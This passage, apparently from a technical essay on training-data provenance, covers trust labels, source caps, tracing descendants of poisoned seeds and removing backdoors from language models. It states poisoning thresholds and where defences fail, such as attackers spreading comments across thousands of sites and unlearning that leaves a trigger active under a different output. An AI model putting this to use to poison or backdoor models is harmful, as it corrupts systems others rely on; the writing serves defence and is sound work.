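In the first row, all five questions get the lowest level, even if four of them seem to come directly from the encyclopedia, because the comment was also in the generator's prompt and could have affected what the questions covered or left out. If each source has its own prompt, the comment's label applies only to the questions generated from the comment.

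The label also has to cover choices about which data to keep. If the developer keeps only the three questions that scored best in the joint comparison, the comment may have affected which encyclopedia questions were kept. *SPA* gives a low label to any step that runs only because of low-trust data. It also keeps a summary of an untrusted email untrusted, so text doesn't become trusted when a model rewords it. *Trident* (2026), another system for agents, treats anything an agent wrote in an earlier task as untrusted at the start of the next. The equivalent in a data pipeline would be to avoid labeling last year's synthetic dataset as the developer's own text when it is reused.

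Searching the output for words from the comment would be less reliable. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) argues that untrusted text also influences a model through rewording, decisions and stored memories, which an exact match would miss. The lowest-trust rule avoids this problem because it treats every input as if it had an effect.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. That result concerns preventing actions, such as sending an email. A trust label on a training example doesn't prevent anything until the developer decides what to do with examples at each trust level.

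### When everything is untrusted

One objection is that nearly all the data will end up at level 0, a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls "label explosion". Nobody can yet track precisely which inputs affected a language model's output, so the output has to carry the labels of all of them, and after a few steps the labels no longer distinguish anything. The problem is worse for training data because most of it comes from the open web. On a strict reading, the generator's weights are also an input, and the generator learned from the web, so even documents it writes from a developer's own brief would be untrusted.

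Several things can help:

- **Smaller units.** FIDES can label each field of a document separately, so a comment need not affect the label of the article above it, provided that no model reads them together.
- **Narrow outputs.** FIDES also records how much information an output can hold. A developer may decide to trust a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, because it holds only one bit.
- **Endorsement.** Someone with the authority to do so can declare an untrusted item acceptable for a stated purpose, for example after checking the claim about lead against a laboratory test.
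- **Measuring influence.** The developer can run the generator again without the comment and see whether the questions change. This at least doubles the cost, and a model's output varies between runs anyway.

Restricting a model to a small set of outputs protects data pipelines less than it protects agents. A page's rating from 0 to 5 holds about 2.6 bits, which is too little to carry an instruction, but an attacker who wants the page in the corpus needs only a favourable rating.

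The objection is mostly right about labels with two values. Costa and colleagues describe a richer label, the set of people who could have written the text. Combining two texts combines their sets. On a web corpus, such labels would rarely justify trusting anything, but a developer could still use them to find the examples that an anonymous commenter on a particular site could have influenced, and then limit or remove them.

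### Treating comments differently from articles

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to data pipelines, none of which they tested.

The first is text extraction that recognises comments, so that the developer can delete them or filter them separately from the rest of the page. If the developer deleted a hypothetical 90% of comment sections this way, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the corpus would have to try about 1.9 million pages instead of 190,000. Deleting comments would also remove useful discussions.

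The second is to use the author class directly, by flagging pages that let people post without an account or giving those pages less weight in training. This would affect many honest pages, and an attacker could respond by registering accounts.

The third is to compare captures of the same page over time and treat the page as riskier if new comments have appeared. This would expose a sudden campaign across thousands of old pages. It wouldn't catch comments posted before the first capture, and it would also flag busy news sites, which get new comments every hour. NSA's guidance quotes researchers who doubt that changes to a web page can serve as a signal of trust, because there is no realistic limit to how much an ordinary page changes.

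Graf and colleagues also suggest that websites require accounts, limit how fast people can post and use moderation tools that catch repetitive comments. A few platforms, such as WordPress, run a large share of comment sections, so a change to one of them could protect many sites. But website operators would carry the burden of protecting somebody else's model.

### Caps on each source

A cap limits how many training examples can come from one source. If an attack needs *n* examples and the cap is *k*, the attacker needs at least *n / k* sources. In the original version of Rapid Response, a single jailbreak could yield 1,000 variants. With a cap of 10 variants per jailbreak, an attacker would have to supply 100 jailbreaks to get 1,000 variants.

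The cap has to cover everything generated from a source, or five rewrites of one page would count as five sources. It also needs to be a fixed number of documents rather than a percentage. The open model OLMo 2 32B trained on about 3.2 billion documents. Capping anonymous comments at 0.01% of that corpus would still allow 320,000, far more than the 250 documents that were enough to create a simple backdoor.

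Caps work badly against someone who can pose as many sources. A comment campaign is spread over thousands of websites, so a cap per website would barely affect it. A single cap on all anonymous comments would affect it, but a cap low enough to stop 250 documents would exclude almost every comment. Caps work better on small fine-tuning sets, where developers know their contributors and one seed can account for a noticeable share of the data.

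A cap on each source's influence can also fail when datasets overlap. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the ancestry of 83 popular fine-tuning datasets and found that 46% of one, open-instruct-v1, was redundant because the same source had entered by more than one route. Counting examples per dataset would not have revealed this.

### Removing the descendants of a bad seed

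When a developer discovers a bad seed, the records make it possible to find everything that came from it:

1. Mark every example whose record lists the seed.
2. Mark every example, score, rubric or prompt whose record lists something already marked.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.
4. Remove the marked items, or set them aside for testing.

If the water-filter page produced five questions and a model paraphrased each three times, the search finds 20 examples. If someone also used one of the questions as a sample in the prompt for 10,000 others, it finds those too. Most of them are probably harmless. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) notes that provenance alone doesn't establish whether keeping or removing a generated example would improve a later model, so the developer would have to test the larger group before deciding.

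Existing software can keep some of these records. OpenLineage is an open specification for recording how data moves between processing steps, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes MLflow2PROV, which extracts lineage from common machine-learning tools. Neither helps with a public dataset whose creators kept no records.

Li, Shang and colleagues had language models read datasets' documentation, papers and code pages to trace the data back to its sources. Starting from 83 datasets, they traced a network of 430, joined by 971 links. Two mathematics datasets contained many questions from the Omni-Math benchmark. A third, Caco-1.3M, drew on both and so inherited 38% of the benchmark, although its creators never added it directly. A poisoned example could spread along the same path, though nobody had planted these questions.

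The method works even after heavy rewriting because it follows documented links instead of comparing texts. For the same reason, it can't find a source that the creators left out or concealed. Its models also process pages that strangers wrote, so a false statement about a dataset's origins could end up in the graph. The researchers had people review the models' low-confidence links, but this would miss a false link that the models extracted with high confidence.

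### Working back from bad behaviour

Developers often notice a problem in a model first and then have to find the data responsible. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that takes about 4.5 seconds to search a model's entire training data, 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest model, for passages that match the model's answer word for word. The researchers warn that a match doesn't mean the passage caused the answer. Exact matching also fails when text is reworded. When *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) renamed the variables in pieces of code, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first, except for very short pieces.

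Other tools look for similar meaning. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a piece of insecure code that a user has reported. A language model describes the flaw, a search finds similar code in the training data, and the model decides which files contain the same flaw. In most tests, the researchers hid 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean files, and they report high accuracy against ten kinds of attack. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) compares the model's internal representations instead, and found backdoor examples with nearly 100% precision in a set of about 5,000, 5% of them poisoned. Both methods need an example of the bad behaviour to start from, so they can't trace a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

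In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to name the dataset behind an answer when a developer adds a special marker to the prompt. The models were right about 96% of the time across five datasets. A separate small classifier did slightly better, at 98%, but its accuracy collapsed when the researchers restricted answers to a single letter. The five datasets covered different subjects, such as medicine and dangerous knowledge, which probably made them easier to tell apart. The method also names only the dataset, so it would not distinguish ten poisoned examples from the rest of an otherwise good dataset.

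### What the model keeps

Deleting the bad examples helps the next training run, but a model already trained on them keeps their effects until the developer retrains or repairs it.

Retraining without the poisoned examples is the surest way to remove a backdoor, but it works only if the search for them was thorough. *Potion* (2024), a study of image classifiers, explains that if a developer has found only some of them, even retraining from scratch brings the backdoor back. The same could happen with language models. If an attacker placed 2,500 documents and the developer removed 90% of them, the remaining 250 would still be enough for the simplest backdoor.

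Unlearning is a less compute-intensive approach that tries to remove the influence of chosen examples from a finished model. *Position* (2026) describes experiments by Pawelczyk and others in which unlearning methods often failed to remove the poisoned behaviour, even when researchers gave them every poisoned example. These failures occurred across several attacks and types of model. One common method trains the model to do badly on the poisoned examples. According to *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), this can leave the trigger working but redirect it to a different wrong answer, so the model would pass a test for the original behaviour.

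*BackFlush* (2026) reports that adding new data to a model and then making the model unlearn it also removed existing backdoors. One version of the method made the model less useful, but another preserved its abilities. The NSA recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poison, but notes that this works only during training. Even then, the approach calls for caution, since matching clean data sometimes made the poison more effective in dilution experiments by Clarke and colleagues.

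As a stopgap, DebugLM lets a developer add a dataset's tag to the prompt, which makes the model refuse nearly all questions related to that dataset while answering others normally. The model's weights still contain what it learned from the dataset, and the block stops working if someone leaves out the tag.

The search for descendants should also include models. If a poisoned model wrote training data for a student, the student may have the same fault even though none of the original documents appear in its training set. If another company developed the student, it would need the first company's records to find out.
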